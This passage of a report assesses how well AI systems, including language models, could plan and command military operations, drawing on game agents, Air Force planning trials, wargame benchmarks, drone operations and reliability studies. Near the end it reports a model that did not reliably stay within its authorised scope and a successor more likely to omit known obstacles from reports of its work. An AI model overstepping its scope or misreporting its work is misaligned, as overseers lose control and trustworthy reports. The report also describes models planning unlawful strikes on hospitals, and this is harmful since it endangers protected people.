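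If a language model commanded aircraft, its orders would pass to learned controllers or mission autonomy software, and an order to attack from two sides would be only as good as the software that flies the attack. Code that picks the weakest enemy in range, as StarEvolve's does, can also win battles for a poor commander and make the language model look better than it is.

HIMA also provides evidence that a mixture of advice helps. Its three smaller models, with about 4.5 billion parameters in total, won 82 per cent of their games at level 7, while a single model with seven billion parameters and the same kind of planner won 20 per cent. Each of the three had learned a different style of play, which gave the planner alternatives to choose from. When Ahn and colleagues separated the models by how they opened the game, they won no games at level 7, so the way the work was divided mattered more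 than the number of models.

South Korea's arms procurement and defence research agencies partly funded HIMA, but the paper deals only with the game.

### Did the enemy wait?

A commander usually has more time than a pilot, but a test that stops the game for every decision gives him as much as he wants. Ahn and colleagues measured how long the models spent composing replies in a game lasting about 20 minutes:

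share of the game spent waiting = total time for replies ÷ length of the game

The TextStarCraft II agent made 636 requests to its language model in a game of about 1,200 seconds. The replies took an average of 12 seconds each and 7,695 seconds in total, more than six times the length of the game. Unless many of those requests ran at once, the game must have waited for the replies.

StarEvolve probably had the same advantage. Its trained version writes about 1,400 tokens per decision, which would take 14 seconds at 100 tokens a second, but it may have to decide again after 1.5 seconds of game time. *Orak* fetches the game state, runs the model and then applies its action, which also suggests that the enemy stands still while the model runs.

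HIMA shows that a language model can command at a more realistic speed by deciding less often. It made only 11 requests per game, each taking 22.5 seconds, for a total of 247 seconds, or about a fifth of the playing time. The army can keep following the old plan while the model generates a new one.

Ahn and colleagues found that plans covering about three or four minutes worked best. Shorter plans interrupted the strategy, and longer ones left the army following orders that no longer fitted the situation. To avoid following an outdated plan, HIMA discards its plan and generates a new one if more than ten enemy units appear. This takes 22.5 seconds, during which the scripts control the army without new guidance.

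Ma and colleagues report the only results here from real-time matches against people. They trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on GPT-3.5's games and ran it on home computers. It beat a beginner in all ten games, split ten with a Gold player, and lost all 20 against a Grandmaster and a professional. It had learned a narrow style of play, mass-producing one kind of soldier. A larger model might have planned better but responded more slowly, the trade-off that *ROAR* found in its shooting game.

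### How far this is from expert play

StarCraft II sorts its players into seven leagues: Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Master and Grandmaster. Wu and Hu place the level 6 opponent at the top of Silver and level 7 at the bottom of Gold. Even level 10, which cheats, reaches only low Platinum by their estimate. An agent that usually beats "Very Hard" has therefore shown that it can beat an opponent that plays at the level of the lower half of the ladder and never adapts its play.

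The ratings of the people who played Ma and colleagues' model give an idea of the distance that remains. The Gold player had 2,556 points, the Grandmaster 5,001 and the professional 5,918. Shen and colleagues rank their agents with the standard Elo formula, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(difference ÷ 400))

On that scale, the Gold player would beat the Grandmaster less than once in a million games. StarCraft ratings may not follow this formula, and no such formula is reliable at the extremes. But even if a StarCraft point equaled half an Elo point, the Gold player would win only about one game in 1,100.

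Expert players are better than a game's built-in opponent in several ways. Professionals carry out hundreds of actions a minute, and they also scout, hide their intentions and change plans when they see what the opponent is doing. Scripts could supply much of the speed. The other skills are closer to what a military commander does, and playing against a built-in opponent barely tests them because it does not model what its enemy expects.

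These results also don't show the limit of today's models. Apart from GPT-5's handful of games in *Orak*, they come from models released between 2022 and early 2025. GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might do much better, particularly at keeping to a plan. A fair test would have them play ranked games against people at normal speed and report clearly how much of the play was scripted.

### Games nobody has explained

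Another weakness of StarCraft as a test is that language models have been trained on its strategy guides. An army fighting an unfamiliar enemy has no such guide. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a system small turn-based games without instructions. The system has to find out by experiment what its actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win in few moves. People can solve all of the games.

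The best models could do almost none of this when the benchmark came out in March 2026, with a top score of 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 per cent in July, and in September the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent. No higher like-for-like score seems to have appeared by early October.

That figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The lower score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and the higher one for seeing what Astra can do with better support. The gap suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of what had already happened, which language models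 also struggle to do in StarCraft.

A rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months weakens the claim that language models can only repeat strategies from their training. It is also the fastest improvement in any of the games here, and it is in a skill that commanders need, because they have to understand a new enemy before they can beat him.

But the games in ARC-AGI-3 wait for each move, so the benchmark can't show whether a system plays worse under time pressure. Astra did far worse in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games than when the same games paused. ARC-AGI-3 also has no opponent who studies the player, hides things from him or changes the rules because he is winning. What a system learns about a level therefore stays true, whereas an enemy in war would try to change it. Military wargames add opponents and politics, though most of them are also turn-based.

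### EVE Online

In May 2026 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the makers of EVE Online. EVE is a science-fiction game in which thousands of players share one universe, where they mine, trade, build ships and fight wars. One battle in 2014 involved more than 7,000 players and lasted about 21 hours. Players lose destroyed ships for good, so commanders have to think about supply and replacement as well as the current fight.

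The partners plan to proceed in stages and to use offline servers, away from the game's ordinary players. They say current systems lack long-term memory, continual learning, and long-term planning. Continual learning means improving from experience while in use, without a separate round of training. AlphaStar did most of its learning before it played its opponents, and the language models in the StarCraft tests could change their behaviour during a game only through the contents of their prompts or stored records.

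EVE would be a much harder test of these abilities than StarCraft. A StarCraft game lasts perhaps 20 minutes and then resets, whereas an alliance in EVE may spend months preparing for a war and years living with the result. It would also be harder for an AI to learn EVE through practice, because year-long campaigns provide very few complete examples, even on a server that runs faster than real time.

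The partnership does not appear to have published any scores yet. The offline servers are a sensible precaution, but they exclude the players whose alliances, spies and betrayals make EVE's wars hard to plan. An agent that ran a profitable fleet there for months would be good evidence of memory and planning, but showing that it could outwit a human alliance would require testing it against one.

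## Commanding real fleets and formations

AI programs already write military plans much faster than human staffs, and in one US Air Force experiment the best program also produced a larger share of usable plans. But most tests of these programs have taken place in simulations, with people checking the results. Uncrewed ships have sailed thousands of miles under software control, but people chose the targets in the best-known naval drone attacks.

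### What a commander does that a pilot doesn't

A pilot flies one aircraft, whereas a commander decides what each of many units should do. Even a small force gives him a huge number of options. If he has ten aircraft and can send each one to any of four tasks:

possible allocations = 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Most possible allocations are plainly bad, and an experienced commander easily ignores them. A program can search through far more allocations than a commander can, but only if it can reliably tell good ones from bad.

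The commander also has to form a picture of the battle from reports that may be late, incomplete or false. Suppose that one vessel in 20 in some area is hostile, and that a sensor classifies vessels correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the sensor reports a hostile vessel:

chance that it is hostile = (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 per cent

A second, independent sensor that agrees raises the chance to 81 per cent. If the same decoy fooled both sensors, the second report adds almost nothing. A commander therefore needs to know where the reports came from as well as how many agree.

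Fuel, weapons and repairs limit what a commander can do with the units he has. Suppose an aircraft can fly for four hours and its patrol area is an hour away. It can spend two hours on patrol before returning. If refuelling and rearming take another two hours, the whole cycle lasts six hours, so keeping one aircraft on patrol requires three. If a quarter of the fleet is under repair, it requires a fleet of four. An aircraft that runs out of missiles early has to return early, which leaves the area uncovered until the next one arrives.

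Communications may also fail during a mission. Commanders prepare for this by telling their units the purpose of the mission, known as the commander's intent, and what to do if they lose contact. When contact returns, some units will have moved, used up their weapons or been lost, so the commander has to work out the current situation before revising the plan.

### Why language models may enter here first

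In one Air Force experiment, human teams took about 19 minutes to produce a plan. A language model that reasons for a minute would add about 5 per cent to that. A ship at 15 knots moves only about 460 metres in that minute, so a delay that rules out a language model in a dogfight may hardly matter to a naval staff.

Much of a staff's work is also already in text, including reports, intelligence summaries and orders. And an officer can reject a bad plan before any unit moves.

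Slower decisions are no easier, though. A poor allocation may do no visible harm for hours, which makes the eventual failure hard to trace to its cause. Language-model agents in StarCraft II tended to lose track of their plans in long games. Some command decisions are also urgent, such as when missiles are about to reach a group of ships.

### An AI voice on the radio

In August 2025 the US Air Force and Navy tested a program called Starsage as an air battle manager, who watches radar and other sensors and tells pilots by radio where the enemy is and how to position themselves. Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon’s groundbreaking test* reports that pilots of F-16s, F/A-18s and F-35s checked in with Starsage, which compared their reports with the day's flying orders and announced that enough aircraft were airborne for the mission. When the pilots asked about threats,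 it gave a "picture call", a short description of enemy formations, and reported a single group of five aircraft.

Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) also describes the pilots as taking directions. But in Fox's account, the AI mostly gave pilots information. When it told a pilot about five enemy aircraft, for example, he still had to decide what to do about them. The sensor data came from a simulation, a human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a person. Shubhi Mishra, chief executive of the system's maker, Raft, claims that Starsage cut some decisions from minutes to seconds.

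Raft says that in another exercise Starsage talked with crews over live radios, and that operators found its speech almost flawless despite poor audio. The two trials are reasonable evidence that a program can handle military radio traffic, but much weaker evidence that it could work out what is happening when its sensors disagree.

Mishra sees an advantage in giving each pilot his own agent, since a human battle manager has to serve several pilots at once. But that manager can also keep the pilots from all chasing the same target. Separate agents would still need a shared plan to assign targets among the pilots.

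### Plans in seconds

The Air Force has compared AI planning tools with human teams since mid-2025 in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said that not all the AI plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and an officer needs expertise to catch them.

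The Air Force's press release was more upbeat, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out. According to the version in MilitarySpot's *Air Force using AI in complex battlespaces*, the software was about as accurate as people, and one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true, because people under pressure also write plans that wouldn't work.

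If someone has to check each plan, the gain in speed is much smaller:

time to a decision = time to write the plans + (number of plans × time to check each)

If each plan took a minute to check, producing and checking the ten AI plans would take just over ten minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the three human plans. An officer who checked only three of the AI plans would finish in just over three minutes, about six times as fast as with the three human plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No staff could read them all, so software would have to choose which ones the officers saw, and that choice could matter as much as the plans themselves.

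In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had to solve problems ranging from standard Air Force tasks, such as rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, to less familiar ones, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's results. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. The human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

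The Air Force judged the plans itself, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said the organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under stress people forgot material that the software retained. The company with the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so its program could use them. A real staff might not have time to do that during a battle.

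The comparison is also between the best of several tools and the typical human team, and neither account gives the other tools' scores. Human operators added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation could not fully include them. Evaluators rated the plans, but neither account describes anyone carrying them out against an enemy who reacted. The 97 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that a well-prepared program can write plans that officers accept, but weaker evidence that the plans would succeed.

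It is also unclear how many of the tools used language models. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, and that the risk was greatest with language models unfamiliar with military jargon. He also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Writing possible plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equal time, eliminating one would save about 8 per cent of the total.

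The Air Force has since begun to connect the steps. In May 2026 it linked tools from different companies to identify what was happening, match weapons or other capabilities to it, and write plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, as saying that his team could now do five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data, and the U.S. Air Force's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* (2026) describes the participants themselves as the expert evaluators.

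Another DASH experiment followed in July. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, its scenarios included logistics and rules of engagement that changed during play, which brought them closer to a commander's real problems. The Air Force's account does not include the share of plans that were usable. Ohlund wants future experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would test command better but would be harder to score.

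### What wargame benchmarks found

Researchers have tested language models more directly with questions about wargames. *WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,208 questions from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. The questions covered understanding the situation, reading the opponent and choosing a policy. The study compared the models with about 150 people of different skill levels.

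| Task | Skilled people | Less skilled people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation | 79.9 (all participants) | Not separated | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) |
| Reading the opponent | 85.7 | 77.9 | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Choosing a policy | 92.3 | 45.0 | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) |

The models judged the positions of individual units fairly well but had trouble combining the details. On questions about the whole situation, people scored 85.9 and the best model scored 37.5. Models also struggled to predict what an opponent would do, even when the question described the opponent's attitude to risk. DeepSeek R1, for example, scored 31.1 when the opponent was a risk-taker.

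Accuracy also fell as plans got longer, from 60–70 per cent on sequences of 50 to 100 steps to 35–40 per cent on complete campaigns of more than 150 steps. When a plan had to change mid-game, even the best models reached only 45 per cent of expert performance.

Yin and colleagues also had a language-model agent play 16 wargame scenarios against the platform's demonstration opponents. The agent set objectives, and ordinary code turned them into detailed plans. It won about 41 per cent of its games on average, with 63 per cent against the blue opponents but only 19 per cent against the red ones.

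These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current ones would do. Also, a language model from the same family as one of the tested models graded the policy answers.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, in January and February 2026. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed names that might reveal the conflict, and asked each model to draft a plan as the commander of one side. They gave each plan up to three points each for its targets and its allocation of forces, and up to two each for timing and for protecting its own troops, then divided the total by ten.

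Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 0.84. It scored 0.94 in open country, 0.80 in cities, and 0.76 when one side was more than three times as strong as the other. In those uneven fights, models sometimes withdrew too early or ordered attacks that could not succeed.

When Li and colleagues then deleted 40 per cent of the sentences in each scenario, Claude's score fell to 0.74, and at 60 per cent it fell to 0.52. Replacing 40 per cent of the facts with contradictory reports lowered it to 0.48. False information therefore lowered the score more than a larger amount of missing information did, which suggests that an enemy might gain more by deceiving such a system than by jamming its reports.

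When models had too little information, they rarely asked for more or became cautious. They often just compared the numbers of troops on each side. When two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other.

The benchmark also measured how often plans obeyed the laws of war. Claude's plans complied in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal limit applied. Across all the models, disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 per cent. Models small enough for a laptop did far worse, and often ordered strikes on hospitals with no mention that the law protects hospitals. They also took 17 to 31 seconds to decide, against a target of five. Asking models to reason first raised legal compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, but decision quality by only 0.02.

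Three of the nine language models under test also marked the plans. In a check on 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts about legal violations 85 to 93 per cent of the time. This agreement supports the legal scores more than the tactical ones, because the experts who designed the marking scheme specialised in military law.

### What a text scenario leaves out

Language models can write plans that read well but can't be carried out. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *IFPV* that the models don't handle weapon ranges, ammunition or battlefield geometry precisely, so they may send a unit along a route it can't take or use the same resource twice.

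Huang and colleagues divided the planning among several agents that explored routes, assessed the situation and coordinated the units. They also added a program that checked the plan against fixed rules. In simulation, this system raised mission success by 19.4 per cent over a language model that wrote the whole plan in one step, and cut the cost of the operation by 41.7 per cent. They then gave the enemy a model that predicted where the most important units would go. This enemy suppressed the attacking force 31.8 per cent more than a scripted enemy did, so plans that succeed against a scripted enemy may still have serious weaknesses.

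A single written question also leaves out how a battle changes over time. In *WARBENCH*, the scenario ends when the model submits its plan, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would detect that a convoy is late, that half its missiles are gone, or that the enemy has guessed its plan. *WARBENCH* also withholds information at random, whereas a real enemy chooses what to hide.

### Uncrewed ships

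Uncrewed ships have made more progress with long voyages than with combat. In late 2020, a vessel from the Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord programme travelled more than 4,700 nautical miles from the US Gulf Coast to California. The Pentagon said the ship was in autonomous mode for about 97 per cent of the journey, with people in control through the Panama Canal. The voyage tested navigation and machinery but did not involve choosing targets.

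DARPA's NOMARS (No Manning Required Ship) programme went further by leaving out everything a crew would need, so its 180-foot vessel, Defiant, has no living quarters or bridge. DARPA christened it in August 2025 in preparation for a long trial at sea. Because no one would be aboard to fix a pump, the designers built in spare capacity so the ship can keep going if some equipment fails. A commander would still have to know how much had failed before giving the ship another task. Like the Overlord voyage, Defiant's trials were meant to test endurance rather than the choice of targets.

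The US Navy also wants armed uncrewed ships. In 2021 the Overlord ship Ranger launched an SM-6 missile in a test, though the Pentagon did not claim that the ship's software had chosen the target. In 2025 the Navy combined its plans for medium and large uncrewed ships into a programme called Modular Attack Surface Craft, whose vessels would carry weapons and sensors in containers.

Coordinating several drone boats can be difficult even without an enemy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled, and another hit it and jumped over its deck.

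Ukraine's naval drones have done far more fighting. In February 2024, they sank the Russian missile corvette Ivanovets with several Magura V5 boats, which struck one after another. Human operators watched through cameras, steered the boats over a radio or satellite link, and chose the target. In May 2025, Ukraine said that missiles from its naval drones had shot down Russian Su-30 fighters. Because people directed these attacks too, the Black Sea campaign provides very little evidence that software can command uncrewed boats, though it is strong evidence that such boats can threaten a navy.

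### Groups of drones and mixed fleets

Small groups of flying drones have come closer to making decisions together. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones worked out when each would drop its bombs. The drones thus did a small part of the work of command by dividing up a task while fighting a live enemy. They did not have to decide which of several tasks mattered most, or hold anything back for the next day.

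No public test appears to have shown an AI directing a mixed fleet, such as ships and aircraft, against a live opponent who was free to adapt.

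## How reliable the systems are

Most results so far are averages or best runs, which don't show whether a commander could depend on a system in battle. A system that usually works may still be useless there, because small error rates add up over a long mission and an enemy will look for ways to make it fail. Language models are still inconsistent at emergency procedures in a simulated light aircraft, and researchers have repeatedly beaten game programs that outplay every human.

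### How small errors add up

Suppose an air force has 100 uncrewed aircraft, and each has a 90 per cent chance of returning from any one mission. After 20 missions each, about 12 would be left. If the chance were 99 per cent, about 82 would be left. Failures would also endanger other crews, who plan around these aircraft. If a drone that should jam an enemy radar fails on one mission in ten, the bomber crews behind it are exposed on those missions.

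The same arithmetic applies within a mission if errors are independent and the system can't repair any of them, as in LeCun's calculation about long answers. If each of five steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, as in the Drone-Bench example, all five succeed together 59 per cent of the time. If each of fifty decisions is correct 99 per cent of the time, all fifty are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent would require the system to make each decision correctly about 99.9 per cent of the time.

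Systems that can correct their mistakes do much better than this. PHANG-MAN made up to 3,000 tactical choices in a fight, yet it lost only 57 of its 300 test fights. If each choice had carried a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the fight, it would have survived only about 5 per cent of full-length fights. Most of its bad choices must have been harmless or repairable, since it could choose again a tenth of a second later.

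Recovery reduces the error rate that counts:

effective error rate = error rate × (1 − share of errors repaired)

If the system notices and repairs four-fifths of its errors, a sequence of fifty decisions, each 99 per cent likely to be right, succeeds about 90 per cent of the time instead of 61. If it can try each of the five steps a second time with the same chance of success, the mission succeeds 95 per cent of the time instead of 59. But the system has to notice the error while there is still time to act. It may have time to correct a poor heading, but it will rarely have time to stop a missile fired at the wrong aircraft. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that language-model agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the single steps.

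Errors are often not independent either, which can help or hurt. If all five steps fail for the same reason, such as the loss of satellite navigation, they also succeed together, and the mission works 90 per cent of the time. But a shared cause is dangerous for a group of aircraft. Suppose ten drones attack and only one has to get through. If each fails independently one time in ten, all ten will almost never fail together. If they run the same software and its flaw appears on one mission in ten, all ten fail on that mission. Copying software to every aircraft in an air force at once, which Bayraktar counts as an advantage, also copies the software's flaws.

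### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The tasks include engine failures, electrical fires and landing gear that won't extend. The test assumes that a human is flying the aircraft while the model reads the instruments and sets switches, fuel valves and other controls through software. To restart an engine, the model has to take the steps that would restart it and can't simply declare that it is running again.

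A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal without breaking any safety rules, which come from each aircraft's handbook. A model that restores electrical power while a fire is still burning fails the run, even if it later puts everything right. The models received neither the emergency procedures nor a checklist, and the software didn't alert them when they broke a safety rule. Each model attempted each task three times. The table gives results for six of the 12 models, and its last column shows how many tasks each would have solved on all three attempts if its chance of success had been the same on every run.

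| Model | Runs that succeeded | Runs without a safety violation | Tasks solved in all three runs | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% | 21% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% | 15% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 90.0% | 20.5% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28.3% | 86.3% | 12.3% | 2% |

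GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it solved only 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4 per cent) in all three runs. It succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs overall. With that same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 38 per cent of them all three times, so its failures cluster on particular tasks. The clustering is only partial, because the model succeeded in 42 of 102 runs on the other 34 tasks, which means at least 21 of them had mixed results.

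Failures that cluster are easier to fix, because a few repeated tests reveal which tasks cause them. Engineers can then add the missing instructions, or leave those tasks to a person. Scattered failures are harder to predict, but a second check may catch them. For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missed in failed runs were ones the model completed in another attempt at the same task. The model could do those steps, so a program that made it follow a checklist might help more than further training.

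A second check does not help when the checker makes the same mistake. After an electrical fire, DeepSeek V4 Pro left the standby battery off while restoring power, on the grounds that the fire procedure had included switching it off. That is reasonable in general but wrong for this Cessna. Yuan and colleagues found that several models gave the same mistaken reasons, concentrated in four kinds of emergency that covered 20 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs on those tasks, compared with 80 per cent on 20 other tasks that were about equally hard for the weakest models.

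Stronger models did only slightly better on the tasks with shared mistakes. Across all 12 models, a 10-percentage-point increase in overall success went with an increase of about 4 points on those tasks and about 14 on the comparison tasks. Giving the models the right handbook might close much of the gap, but the team didn't test this. The problem could be worse in a fighter, because the handbooks for these two light aircraft are public and may have been in the models' training data, while much of a fighter's documentation is secret.

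The headline scores make the models look somewhat more dangerous than they were. In two-thirds of failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as shutting down the right engine, but missed something less important. The test didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. But newer models aren't automatically more consistent. GLM-5.2 solved half as many tasks in all three attempts as its predecessor did. The test also had no enemy and didn't require the models to fly.

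### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures reliability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the task length at which the curve puts the model's chance of success at half. Task length is the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

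The horizon shrinks quickly if the user demands more reliability. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's type of curve, fitted to those two points, gives:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)^0.81

At a 99 per cent success rate, the odds are 99 to 1, and the task length comes out at about half a minute. This is a rough illustration, because it extends the curve far beyond the two points. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR publishes no 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR expects such a horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others.

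In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80 per cent horizon on the same chart at about 4 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few tasks that were long enough for the best models to fail. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

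Independent checks support the trend in time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

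A model can be consistent on individual tasks near its 50 per cent horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of such tasks, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest. A commander who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those, which would make it more useful to him than its average suggests. He would have to test it on his own tasks to find out which those are, because the horizon alone doesn't show this.

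### Why software tasks may not predict combat

Models do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. Success also varied by type of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam calculates from company data that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

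Naam's OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the gap, because METR times people who are new to a task, and company experts may finish the same work much faster. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports the same conclusion, reporting that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

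Combat differs from METR's tasks in ways that METR itself has listed, as Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for judgement. None of the tasks involves working with or competing against other agents, few make the model economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise a mistake heavily. In combat, an enemy competes with the system, fuel and missiles run out, and one mistake can destroy the aircraft. METR's tasks also do little to test whether a system can react within a second or two.

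METR has started to test AI models' judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update from November with evidence on AI research work. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A commander's decisions resemble this task in that nobody can check them immediately.

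The growth in time horizons on software tasks is some evidence that language models will become more useful to military engineers. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels, and a model that can finish longer software tasks can also build better flight software. But there is no sound basis for converting a 16-hour horizon into a number of hours of air combat.

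### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Ordinary tests measure how a system does in the situations that testers happen to choose, whereas an enemy tries to choose the one where it does worst. Suppose an AI pilot always wins in 99 of 100 kinds of situation and always loses in the other one. A tester who picks situations at random will record a success rate of about 99 per cent, but an enemy who can find and create the losing situation will win every time.

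The clearest example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

The attacking program's main trick was to let the Go program KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surround that ring itself. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Such rings are rare in normal play, so training had probably done little to teach KataGo how to judge them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help.

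Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences for the programs in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, each against a newly trained attacker. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, but the new attacker won 91 per cent of the games. The team then trained a defender and an attacker against each other over several rounds, but another new attacker won 81 per cent. When they replaced the usual type of neural network with a different one, the attacker won 78 per cent. Some of the defences stopped the old attack, but none stopped the new ones, most of which were variations on the ring.

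This result is worrying for combat software because Go should be easy to defend. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can train as much as its makers can afford. In an air battle, an attacker can manipulate many more things, including sensor readings.

The Go researchers had a copy of the program and could play against it as often as they liked. An enemy air force might have to capture an aircraft or steal its software to do the same. But people sometimes need far fewer attempts to find a weakness, as MaNa showed against AlphaStar and the public showed against OpenAI Five. An attacking pilot also has to survive long enough to use the weakness, so some that work in a simulator would be hard to exploit in the air.

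Self-play alone is not enough, since in Go it produced both the superhuman skill and the weakness. Training against opponents like DeepMind's exploiters removes only the flaws they find, and failing to find more does not prove that none remain.

### What cooperative test flights can show

The X-62A's safety pilots never had to take control during its dogfights, but the pilot of the other aircraft was also trying to avoid a collision. An enemy might threaten a collision to force the AI into a predictable turn.

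More flights of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. Even a thousand successful intercepts like the 27 in HAVE HEAT would show only that the failure rate is probably low against targets that behave like the T-38 in that test. They wouldn't show how often the AI would fail against a pilot who had studied it and was trying to spoil the intercept.

To measure that, testers would have to let skilled opponents fight the same software repeatedly, use any safe tactic and apply what they learned in later fights. Testers could run most of these fights in a simulator and then test the most damaging tactics with real aircraft. The most informative result would be the AI's score after its opponents had stopped finding new ways to win.

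A system also has to stay within its orders when no enemy is interfering. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the safety report for that model, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

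## Milestones still to reach and dated forecasts

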